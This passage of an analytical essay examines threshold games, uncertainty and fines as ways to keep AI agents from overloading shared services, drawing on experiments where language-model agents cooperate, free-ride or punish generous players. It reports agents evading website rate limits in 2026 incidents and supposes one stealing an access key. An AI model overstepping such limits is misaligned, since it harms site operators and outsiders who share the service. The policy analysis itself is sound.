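So far we have assumed that everyone knows the threshold. Agents that use a public website almost never do, and this weakens their reason to hold back. Suppose the number of violators needed to make the database fail is equally likely to be any number from 402 to 601. Once 401 agents violate, each further violation raises the chance of failure by only 1 in 200. An agent with $10 at stake then loses an average of 5 cents by violating and gains $1. Every agent therefore violates, even though they all know that the database will fail if they all do.

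Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) apply this reasoning to countries that emit greenhouse gases in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Without a threshold, the countries face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. Fear of a catastrophe at a known threshold can turn this into a coordination game, in which each country is willing to hold back if the others do. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett adds that a treaty to stay below the threshold then needs no other enforcement, because the prospect of catastrophe is enough to deter countries from breaking it. If countries do not know where the threshold lies, they face the prisoners' dilemma again.

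Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. If a database failure is equally likely to cost each deployer $5 or $15, the expected loss is still $10, so the 501st violator has the same reason to stop.

We can calculate how much uncertainty about the threshold is too much for restraint to last. If the threshold could lie at any of *R* equally likely levels, the agent that takes the total into the danger zone faces an expected loss of *L* ÷ *R*. It holds back if that loss is more than *g*, so restraint can last only while *R* is smaller than *L* ÷ *g*. For the database, this means fewer than ten possible levels, and predicting failure to within ten users out of 1,001 would be very precise for an engineer. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predict a similar dividing line between success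 and failure, and their laboratory experiments support it.

The same problem affects the streetlight. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that if contributors do not know what the light will cost, they often give too little in every equilibrium. Under some assumptions, even a tiny amount of uncertainty has this effect.

Uncertainty about the threshold can occasionally help. McBride (2003) finds that a less certain threshold makes each person more likely to be pivotal, and more willing to contribute, if the public good is valuable enough. Suppose agents know that about 500 others will violate and that the database can handle exactly 600 violations. Then they have no reason to hold back. If they know only that it fails at one of 200 levels around 500, each act has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being pivotal. That would deter an agent whose deployer stood to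 lose $1,000, but not one whose deployer stood to lose $10.

A site that wants restraint therefore has a difficult choice about what to publish. Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that is green when the next purchase will make no difference and yellow when it will trigger an order. A live gauge of a database's load would work similarly. Agents would have a strong reason to stop when the next request would cross the threshold, but they could also see when it was safe to ignore the rate limit.

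### The risk of collective failure

Crossing a threshold does not always lead to disaster; an overloaded database, for example, might recover before anyone notices. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) studies how cooperation spreads when a group that misses a common target risks losses. Players copy whatever seems to work for others. A high risk of losses can sustain cooperation that would otherwise die out.

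If the database fails with probability *r* once too many agents violate, and an agent loses *L* when it fails, then a pivotal agent's expected loss from violating is *r* × *L*. With a gain of $1 and a loss of $10, an agent that knows it is pivotal will hold back only if *r* is above 10%. An agent that is unsure whether it is pivotal will hold back only if the risk or the loss is even larger.

One violation is more likely to cross the threshold in a small group. Suppose 11 agents share a small database that fails if more than five violate. If each of the other ten violates with a probability of 0.5, the chance that exactly five do is about 25%, ten times the figure for 1,000 others. The expected loss from one more violation is then about $2.50, so even a selfish deployer should avoid it. Splitting one large shared service into many small ones could therefore encourage restraint without changing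 the penalty. This would work only if deployers couldn't move their agents to another group after each failure, because otherwise they would have little to lose.

### How well the game fits AI agents

In the game, violators suffer when the shared service fails, which also happens in some real cases. Diners who hold spare tables will one day want a table themselves, and agents that drain a shared pool of credits stop working along with everyone else.

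In most of the incidents of 2026, outsiders bore the harm. If the violator loses nothing when the service fails, *L* is zero. The equilibrium with exactly *T* violators then disappears, because the next agent has no reason to comply. Everyone violates, wherever the threshold is and however well it is known. Fear of disaster can restrain countries or fishermen who would suffer from it, but it does not restrain an agent whose deployer would be unharmed.

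Even a deployer who would suffer from an outage may not get his agent to take that into account. An agent told to find an answer within ten minutes is unlikely to consider tomorrow's outage unless somebody has trained or instructed it to. A developer could train agents to weigh harm to everyone, as Kagan's argument requires. The relevant figure would then be $10 or $252 instead of a few cents. But an agent can't calculate that figure without knowing the threshold and how many others are violating, and it usually knows neither. It doesn't need this information to follow a simple instruction to obey rate limits.

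The other doubtful assumption is that each agent makes its own choice. Suppose one developer's model runs 300 of the 1,001 agents, and each of the other 701 violates with a probability of 0.5, producing about 350 violations in total. If the developer's 300 copies all violate too, the total rises to about 650, far above the threshold of 500, and no single copy could save the database by stopping. If the developer changes the model so that all 300 hold back, the total falls to about 350 and the database is safe. The developer's choice therefore almost certainly decides the outcome.

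This also makes causation easier to investigate. A record of the server's load could help Wikimedia judge whether all the queries it attributes to OpenAI together caused the outage in May, but no record is likely to identify one decisive query.

A developer that controls many copies may still have no reason to restrain them. If its own customers depend on the database, the violations would gain its 300 deployers $300 in total but cost them $3,000, so the developer should hold its agents back out of self-interest. If only outsiders use the database, the developer gains the $300 and loses nothing, unless somebody makes it pay.

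## How do people and AI agents behave in these games?

The calculations so far assume that each player works out which choice benefits them most and makes it. People in laboratory experiments do this only partly. They usually give more to the common good than selfish players would, give less as the game goes on, and will spend money to punish a free-rider. AI agents also depart from the theory, but in different ways, so a measure that works on people may fail on them.

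### People and the risk of collective loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested the threshold problem in an experiment, reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each start with 40 units of money and play ten rounds. Each round, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account, then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, all six lose their savings with a stated probability.

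The target is half of all the money in the game, so an equal share is 20 of each player's 40 units. Whether that is worth paying depends on the risk of losing any saved money if the group misses the target. At a risk of 90%, players who save all 40 units and miss the target keep 4 on average, so they would do much better to pay 20 each and keep 20. At a risk of 10%, they keep 36 on average, and the group does best if nobody pays. At 50%, the two options are worth the same.

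People responded to the risk, but not always enough to protect themselves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later study of AI agents playing the same game, reports that half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%. The groups that failed at 90% knew the exact target and could see every contribution.

Barrett and Dannenberg found that the vast majority of groups gave enough to avoid catastrophe when players knew the threshold, but most gave so little that catastrophe was inevitable when the threshold was uncertain. In their later work, groups almost always failed when the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range. Uncertainty is most harmful when players don't know how likely each possible threshold is. Groups cope better if some members signal early that they will contribute and will share the burden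 equally.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of these experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold and harm grows with each act. Site operators who don't know how much traffic would bring their site down may therefore still gain something by warning visitors that too much would, at least if those visitors are people who need the site.

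### People who can punish one another

Most experiments on free-riding use a game without a threshold. In a common version, four players receive 20 tokens of play money in each of ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the other three gain 1.2 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens a round, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

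People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less. In one group of 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft that compares language models with published human data.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied what happens when players can punish one another at their own expense. In the version Teo uses, a player who has seen the others' contributions can pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone else. A selfish player would never do this in the last round, since he would lose a token and get nothing back. People punish anyway, and the threat of punishment raises contributions. Citing Fehr and Gächter and a later study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, Teo puts the average contribution in the final round at 3.0 tokens without punishment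 and 15.2 with it.

People will also choose to live under a system of sanctions once they have seen it work. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose, in every round, between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Many players started in the group without sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end about 93% had chosen the group with sanctions, where players contributed nearly everything they had.

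Herrmann and colleagues found that some players punish those who contributed most, and that this is much more common in some societies than in others. The usual explanation is that free-riders who were punished take revenge on the cooperators they blame. Where punishing high contributors is common, it removes most of the benefit of allowing punishment.

### AI agents and the risk of collective loss

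Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models, of the kind a firm might run in large numbers, play Milinski's game. In the basic version, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0% to 100%, ten times at each level. The agents saw every past contribution and could add them up, but they did not see a running total.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff over all risk levels |
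|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Three of the models reached the target almost every time, far more often than people did. But all the models except Grok gave about the same amount at a risk of 10% as at 90%. A very cautious player might do that, giving up 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. But caution can't explain why four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, where a contribution protects nobody and costs the contributor money.

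The models gained little from this steady cooperation. None averaged more than 20 units over the eleven risk levels, which is what a group would have averaged by always contributing nothing or by always paying its exact share. A group that paid only when the risk was above 50% would have averaged 25.5.

Grok's and Qwen's agents performed worst, for opposite reasons. Grok's agents kept contributing after the account was full. Qwen's agents gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, but almost all gave nothing in the tenth, so their groups missed the target after contributing most of what it required. Every one of these groups would have reached the target if its members had repeated their ninth-round contributions.

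The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target and called the loss a disaster. Most of the models still contributed at zero risk after Huynh and colleagues replaced this with neutral language, so their default behaviour did not come from the moral tone of the instructions. A sentence saying that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered did change their behaviour. At zero risk, Claude's average contribution fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok still gave 36.7. With this sentence in the prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

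In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked agents whether contributing every round or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. An agent that can explain a penalty may not act on it, so developers need to observe their agents' behavior to learn whether a penalty deters them.

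### Groups that mix different models

Copies of one model can succeed together just because they share a habit, so Huynh and colleagues also had the models play against fixed programs and each other. When five partners never contributed, the target was impossible to reach from the start. Qwen and Grok still gave 12.1 and 11.1 units on average after the game's history had made failure certain, while Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at that point.

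A single different agent could make a group fail. In all-Gemini groups, each agent gave exactly 2 units a round, and the group reached the target in every game. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped the last contribution and the Gemini agents had given nothing extra to make up for it. One defection was pivotal here, as in the threshold model. Groups of Claude or Grok agents gave more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target if one agent skipped a contribution. Of the 323 failed groups with a Qwen agent that gave nothing in the last round, 92% would have succeeded if every such agent had given 2 units instead.

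Some agents also free-rode when grouped with generous ones. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units, about half its usual share. Gemini and Claude also gave less, mostly because they stopped once the account was full.

Deployers will presumably favour agents that earn more, so Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when players copy the model of a higher earner. Within one game, the player who contributes least always ends up with the most, whether or not the group succeeds, so Qwen spread in a population of six who all played the same game. At a risk of 90%, such groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. A Qwen agent still earned more than its partners, but it often made its group fail, and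 it then earned less than a Gemini agent in a group that succeeded.

This gives some reason for hope about large markets, but only under the simulation's conditions. Free-riding did poorly there because an agent that caused a failure was also harmed by it, whereas in most of the 2026 incidents the operator was not.

### Hidden thresholds and crowded bars

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) found that agents often coordinated worse when they could see one another's past choices. Ilami and Heydari used ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model, in games of 20 rounds. The agents could not send messages. Ilami and Heydari varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see, from none to all, and ran each version 12 times.

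In one game, each agent can put up to 20 tokens a round into a shared project. The project pays nothing until the total reaches 800 tokens, then pays every agent 40 tokens in each remaining round. The agents don't know the threshold at first, but they can soon work it out because they learn after each round how far short they are. The game therefore tests free-riding and coordination more than the deep uncertainty that led people to fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

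Ilami and Heydari score a group by its total earnings, with later rounds counting slightly less. Groups whose members saw nothing of one another scored 3,628, and groups whose members saw everything scored 2,793. A group that contributed nothing would score about 2,570, and one that contributed everything for the first four rounds would score more than 5,400. Full visibility therefore eliminated most of the small gain the agents had made by cooperating. Scores fell unevenly as visibility increased, with a recovery at intermediate levels, so the exact shape of the curve deserves little weight.

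The effect was clearer in an ordinary public-goods game, where the score fell from 9,299 with no visibility to 5,514 with full visibility. That is equivalent to the average contribution falling from about 13 tokens a round to about 6. Agents that saw low contributions copied them. High contributions could in principle have spread the same way, but in this model free-riding spread more easily. Of the ways the agents were linked, two clusters joined by a narrow bridge did worst, apparently because free-riding became entrenched within each cluster.

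Another of their games closely resembles the overloaded database. Ten agents each decide whether to go to a bar or stay home. An agent that goes gains 10 points if six or fewer go, but loses 2 if seven or more do. An agent that stays home always gains 1. The group does best when exactly six go each time, scoring about 820 points over the whole game. The agents scored 192 when they could not see one another and 125 when they could. They would have scored 128 if all ten had stayed home every night.

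If ten copies of one model all see an empty bar and draw the same conclusion, they all go, find it crowded, and stay away the next time. These swings can grow when the agents see more of one another. A website that published every visitor's recent behaviour might also enlarge the swings among agents that share a model, though a small model in an invented game is weak evidence for that. The instructions also told the agents that going to the bar was usually the better choice, which probably made the crowding worse.

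The bar is a shared resource that recovers overnight, unlike resources such as fish. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, agents shared a stock that could run out. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise it, smaller models consistently used up the stock despite good intentions. Developers have since released several generations of models, so GovSim's results are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

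### AI agents that can punish or reward

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the game in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

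Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None of the ordinary models free-rode, which the researchers define as giving 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did, and DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave around 14. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time. It could join the group with sanctions at any time, but did so in only 28% of its choices. In one explanation, it wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so it should contribute nothing.

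The finding that reasoning models become free-riders is less general than the paper's title suggests. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, hardly ever free-rode at its low and medium reasoning settings. It mostly gave about half its tokens each round, whatever happened. The o1-preview model free-rode 51% of the time and o3-mini at its high setting 30%, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each. They ran the games in early 2025 on models that are now old. More capable models may well calculate their own advantage more readily, but these results don't show that current models do.

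When the models used sanctions, they rewarded more often than they punished. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, which may encourage cooperation but does not penalize free-riding. It is also unclear whether the sanctions caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups. A model that generally cooperates might both contribute generously and prefer the group with rules.

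Teo avoids that problem by running the same game with and without a punishment stage. He used six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which differ in their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each game, four copies of one model played together for ten rounds under the rules of the human experiments.

| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
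|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | Varies by society |
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Punishment raised people's contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered every model's, by up to 2.3 tokens. Part of the difference is that without punishment, people's contributions dwindled by the last round, and punishment could prevent that decline. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose slightly without it. Still, every model was contributing less than the maximum, so punishment could have raised their contributions too.

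Three of the models punished generous members more than stingy ones, which leaves cooperators even worse off. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, and in two of the three models the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had a grievance. Teo suggests that these agents picked out the most conspicuous contributor. He also found that calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect.

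Teo explains the steady contributions using level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others at all, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to the one below. He argues that a model recognises the type of game, settles on a level it associates with that type, and stays there. The 32-billion model gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, as it should in theory. But it almost never gave less when the prompt announced the final round, so it appeared to respond to the type of game without adjusting to the current round.

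Qwen3-235B, the later model that Huynh and colleagues tested, did react to the last round, but it skipped its payment as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't, which looks like another fixed habit. This result also means Teo's results should not be extended to larger or newer models without testing.

The punishment results have other weaknesses. The tendency to punish high contributors reversed between model sizes and varied with the wording. Teo's software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. And he studied only one family of small models. We can reasonably conclude that letting agents punish each other can fail, but not that it always will.

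### From the laboratory to deployed agents

The agents in these games were told all the rules and had nothing else to do. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki had a research task and a deadline, and no one had told them they were in a social dilemma. An agent that contributes its share when a prompt describes a common account may never notice that a search query uses up a shared resource. The games therefore probably overstate how much restraint a busy agent will show. They could also understate it, because they reward defection with tokens, while an agent in ordinary use may gain nothing from a violation.

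The groups are also small, with three to ten players, while the incidents of 2026 involved hundreds or thousands of agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents (2026)* sets up public-goods, collective-risk and shared-resource games on a much larger scale. Huynh and colleagues cite a simulation of the collective-risk game in which three models wrote the players' strategies. In that simulation, when players copied whoever earned the most, larger groups drifted towards selfish play and low earnings.

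Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7. Rewording the prompt without changing any rules cut Grok's from 35.1 to 20.6. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran three-player games in English and Vietnamese and found that the prompt's language sometimes affected an agent's strategy as much as the model did. Thousands of deployers write their own instructions, often urging an agent to get the best deal for its user. Those instructions are probably closer to the sentence about caring only for one's own payoff than to the prompts that produced the most cooperation.

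Most of the experiments put copies of one model in a group. This setup is fairly realistic for a single developer's research agents, or for a town where everyone uses the same booking assistant. The results are a poor guide to an open website used by many kinds of agents, where one model's behavior can undo the restraint of the others.

Finally, the penalties in these games aren't real, because an agent that loses tokens only gets a different number in its next prompt and has no use for tokens outside the game. A deployer who is fined loses real money and can respond by rewriting the agent's instructions, choosing another model or switching the agent off. Agents may behave more sensibly when used by people who have something to lose than they would alone. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who delegated their decisions in the collective-risk game to artificial agents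 reached the target more often. A penalty could therefore work even if the agent ignores it, provided the deployer notices.

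## What penalty deters a tiny violation?

A fine changes a deployer's behaviour only if it costs the deployer more, on average, than the violation earns. An enforcer can choose how much to spend on catching offenders, how heavily to punish them, and in what form (Becker, 1968, *Crime and punishment*). Spending more raises the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, and that probability multiplied by the size of the penalty is the expected penalty. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a $100 charge that is certain to be imposed.

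Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *f* the fine and *p* the probability of having to pay it. The fine deters the violation when

*p* × *f* > *g*, or equivalently *f* > *g* ÷ *p*

Suppose that evading a site's rate limit for one request is worth 5 cents to a deployer. The fine that cancels out this gain depends on how many violations lead to one:

| Violations that lead to a fine | Fine needed to cancel a 5-cent gain |
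|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 |

These figures assume that the deployer cares only about the average outcome. Becker's formula uses the value a person places on each outcome, so a smaller fine would deter someone who dreads a large loss, while someone who likes risk might need a larger one. A company that runs thousands of agents comes closer to the assumption because good and bad luck average out across them.

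Agents repeat their violations, so they are more likely to be caught at least once. Stigler notes that if the chance of detection is *p* for one offence, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* offences. If each of the New York steakhouse agent's 200 requests an hour broke a rule and one in 1,000 led to a fine, its owner would have a 99% chance of at least one fine within a day. With a $50 fine, the average cost per request would still be 5 cents, so repetition does not change the condition for deterrence, but the owner would soon learn that the fines were real.

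As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Becker argued that the best level of crime minimises the combined loss from crime and the cost of fighting it, so enforcement shouldn't aim to stop every violation. If each fine takes $80 of staff time and one violation in 1,000 leads to a fine, enforcement costs 8 cents per violation, which may be more than the harm the violation does. The total cost falls when the threat of a fine deters violations, because the enforcer then has few fines to collect.

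### Why the fine cannot simply rise

The cheapest policy would seem to be catching very few violators and fining them enormous amounts. Raising a fine from $50 to $50,000 costs an enforcer very little, while catching a thousand times as many violators costs a great deal.

But a deployer who has only $20,000 cannot pay a $50,000 penalty. At a one-in-a-million risk, his expected penalty is at most 2 cents, less than the 5 cents he gains. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. A richer deployer could become judgment-proof too, by running his agents through a company that owns nothing.

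A fine of $50,000 is also far out of proportion to a 5-cent violation. If a million deployers each commit one, they gain $50,000 between them, and the one who gets caught pays the whole amount. Judges and officials would probably hesitate to impose such a fine, and each time they declined, the expected penalty for everyone else would fall.

Larger fines also make mistakes more serious. Suppose a site receives a million requests a day, of which 10,000 are violations, and inspects one request in 1,000. Its reviewers will find about ten violations. If they also mistake 1% of the innocent requests they inspect for violations, they will fine about ten innocent people. A wrongful $50 fine is a nuisance, but a wrongful $50,000 fine could ruin someone. Stigler adds that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, since people who obey the rule can still be punished. That effect is tiny in this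 example, and raising a $50 fine to $50.51 would make up for it. The greater harm is to the innocent people, who lose the fine and whatever they spend defending themselves.

Heavy fines for small violations also remove the reason to avoid worse ones. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If evading a rate limit already carries the heaviest fine the law allows, a deployer whose agent has done so risks no larger fine by letting it steal an access key as well. Stigler therefore wants expected penalties to rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence is never more profitable than a smaller one. Tiny violations would then carry small fines, which deter only if enforcers catch violators fairly often. Better detection would help, but enforcers can also change how they use their existing capacity.

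### When enforcers are overstretched

So far the probability of a fine has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how many others are breaking the same rule. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) explains that because punishment is scarce, the same population can settle at either a high or a low rate of violation.

Suppose 1,000 deployers use a database. Each would gain $1 a day by evading its rate limit, and the fine for doing so is $50. The staff can spot every violator but have time to fine only ten a day, chosen at random.

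| Violators that day | Each one's risk | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | $5.00 | Violators stop |
| 400 | 2.5% | $1.25 | Violators stop |
| 600 | 1.7% | $0.83 | More deployers join in |
| 1,000 | 1% | $0.50 | Everyone continues |

The tipping point is 500 violators, where the expected penalty equals the $1 gain. With fewer violators, violations die out, and with more, they spread to everyone. In general, the tipping point is the number of fines the staff can impose, multiplied by the fine and divided by the gain.

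A short burst of enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect. If all 1,000 deployers are violating and the database's operator borrows enough staff to fine 21 a day, the expected penalty rises to $1.05 and violating no longer pays. Once the violations stop, the usual ten fines a day are enough to keep them from returning.

Compliance can collapse just as quickly. If a model update makes 600 agents start evading the limit on the same morning, each agent's risk of being penalised is too low to deter it, and deployers who had been complying now have a reason to join in. Correlated behaviour is therefore especially dangerous for an enforcer with limited capacity. If violations spread gradually, the first violators would face a high risk, but a simultaneous jump can take the number of violations past the tipping point at once.

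### Concentrating on a few targets

An overstretched enforcer can deter more violations by announcing whom it will punish first. Kleiman gives a two-person example in the Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, breaking it carries a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished, for an average cost of $7.50. That is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both prefer to break the rule.

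Now the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al obeys, because $10 is less than $15. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to pay, so he obeys too. Violations fall from two a round to zero, and punishments from one to zero, with no extra enforcement capacity.

The database could do the same by numbering its users and announcing that it will always fine the ten violators with the lowest numbers. Users 1 to 10 would be certain to pay $50 if they violated, so they comply. Users 11 to 20 would then be the lowest-numbered violators, so they comply too, and so on down the list. This works only if each user believes that everyone with a lower number will follow this reasoning and comply.

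*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) contains a more modest result for tax audits. In its example, a false deduction is worth $100, the penalty is $1,000, and the authority has enough staff to audit 6% of taxpayers. Auditing everyone at that rate creates an expected penalty of $60 and deters nobody. If the authority instead audits only people whose surnames begin with A to M, at a rate of 12%, their expected penalty is $120 and they stop cheating, while everyone from N to Z continues to cheat.

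The two results differ because an audit takes staff time even when the taxpayer is honest. Lando and Shavell's auditors must keep auditing the first half of the alphabet, while Kleiman's enforcer spends capacity only on violators and can move on once they comply. A site whose software flags violations and whose staff spend their time identifying deployers and hearing appeals could work down a list. A site that struggles to find violations can protect only part of its service this way.

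Lando and Shavell also explain when concentration fails. It fails if people don't know they are in the targeted group, or if they can leave it, as drivers do when they avoid a heavily patrolled road. Concentration may not help if most violators gain very little, since even a small, uniform risk then deters many of them. And if the enforcer can buy more capacity at a constant price, any effort worth making for half the population is worth making for all of it.

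In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) tested enforcement in an announced order on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were late with their property tax. The district could make banks hand over money from about 400 people a month. It handled one randomly chosen group as usual, warning everyone at once and later seizing money, mostly from those who owed most. In the other group, the researchers ranked people each week by how much the district could expect to collect for its effort. The top 400 received a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which the district would seize the money. The next 400 heard that it would do so within 12 weeks, and the rest received no such promise.

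The district seized money almost equally often in both groups, 533 times with the ranking and 531 without. Over five months it collected 9.2% more tax from the ranked group, or 7.5% more after an adjustment for large payments. This gain is worthwhile, but it is far from the collapse in violations that the theory predicts. People took time to respond, and being in the second 400 barely affected them. Legal writs worked about as well as a place in the top 400, even though the district enforced them only weakly, so taxpayers were evidently not just calculating expected penalties.

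The district also knew who owed what, and its taxpayers could not escape by changing their names. An enforcer dealing with agents would have neither advantage. If it ranked accounts, a deployer near the top of the list could move to the bottom by opening a new account. It would have to rank people and companies instead, which requires someone to link their accounts first. Kleiman and Kilmer find that concentrating enforcement works better after a warning, and *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes, describes direct, explicit messages to likely offenders as a key part of the method. A site would have to identify a deployer before it could send such a message.

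### Lower penalties for self-reporting

An enforcer can persuade some violators to identify themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study schemes in which people who report their own violations pay a certain penalty instead of risking an uncertain one. With a $50 fine and a one-in-1,000 chance of paying it, the expected penalty for staying silent is 5 cents, so an enforcer can offer to settle for slightly less than that. Violators still lose about as much on average, so the scheme deters them almost as well. The enforcer saves the cost of finding violators who report, and those violators no longer risk a large fine.

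Collecting 5 cents from one diner would cost more than 5 cents. The scheme makes more sense for a company that can search its logs and report 100,000 violations at once. It would pay just under $5,000 in a single payment, instead of waiting for about 100 separate fines of $50.

Self-reporting cannot replace detection. If the enforcer catches only one violation in a million, the expected penalty on a $50 fine is five thousandths of a cent, and nobody has a reason to report unless the penalty for reporting is even smaller. Violators must also know what their agents did. A company that searches its logs has to pay for the search and for any violations it finds, but if it never looks, it pays only when someone else catches it. OpenAI's review of its own logs could take months. The discount for self-reporting would have to cover the cost of such a search, or the law would have to require one.

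### Who should pay

A penalty works only on someone who can weigh it and change what agents do. Agents themselves are poor targets because they have no money of their own to lose, and their response to a threat depends on their training and on what they can observe. Most of the models tested by Huynh and colleagues and by Teo did not respond to risks and punishments as people do. An agent may also dismiss a threat as a bluff.

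A deployer controls the agent and usually receives the gain from a violation, so a fine on the deployer directly offsets that gain. However, deployers are numerous and hard to identify, and some do not know what their agents are doing. Fines may still work indirectly. If deployers can tell which models lead to fines, they will avoid those models, and the developers will have a reason to fix them.

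Rare fines are much less objectionable when they fall on the developer, which can correct every copy of its model at once. Suppose a developer's model runs ten million agents, each of which commits one 5-cent violation a day. If an enforcer traces one violation in 1,000 to the model and charges the developer $50 for each, the developer pays about $500,000 a day. With 10,000 cases a day, that total would rarely vary by more than 2% through chance. The developer pays roughly what the violations were worth, whereas an individual fined $50 for a single 5-cent violation would pay a thousand times his gain. If a $1 million change to the model would stop the violations, the developer would recover the cost in two days.

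*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, makes a related case for acting on whoever supplies a shared model. It concerns cyberattacks on financial firms and contains no measurements of real agents. It argues that a model becomes a more attractive target as more firms use it, because an attack on it does more damage. A supervisor can make the attack harder by dealing directly with the model's provider.

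In another part of the theory, each firm protects itself only against harm that comes back to it and ignores the harm it passes on to others. Its best choice does not depend on what the others do, so there is no better equilibrium that a temporary campaign could move the firms to. The proposed remedy is a compulsory minimum of protection that rises with the number of others a firm can harm. Developers whose agents burden outsiders have the same incentive to do too little.

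Fining the developer has drawbacks. A deployer who tells his agent to ignore rate limits has no reason to stop if someone else pays the fine. The developer may pass the cost on to all its customers, including those whose agents follow the rules. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot change the copies that other people run. It therefore makes sense to fine deployers for violations they instructed or chose to allow, and developers for violations that recur across many deployers' agents, though the law may assign liability differently.

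### When detection moves the harm

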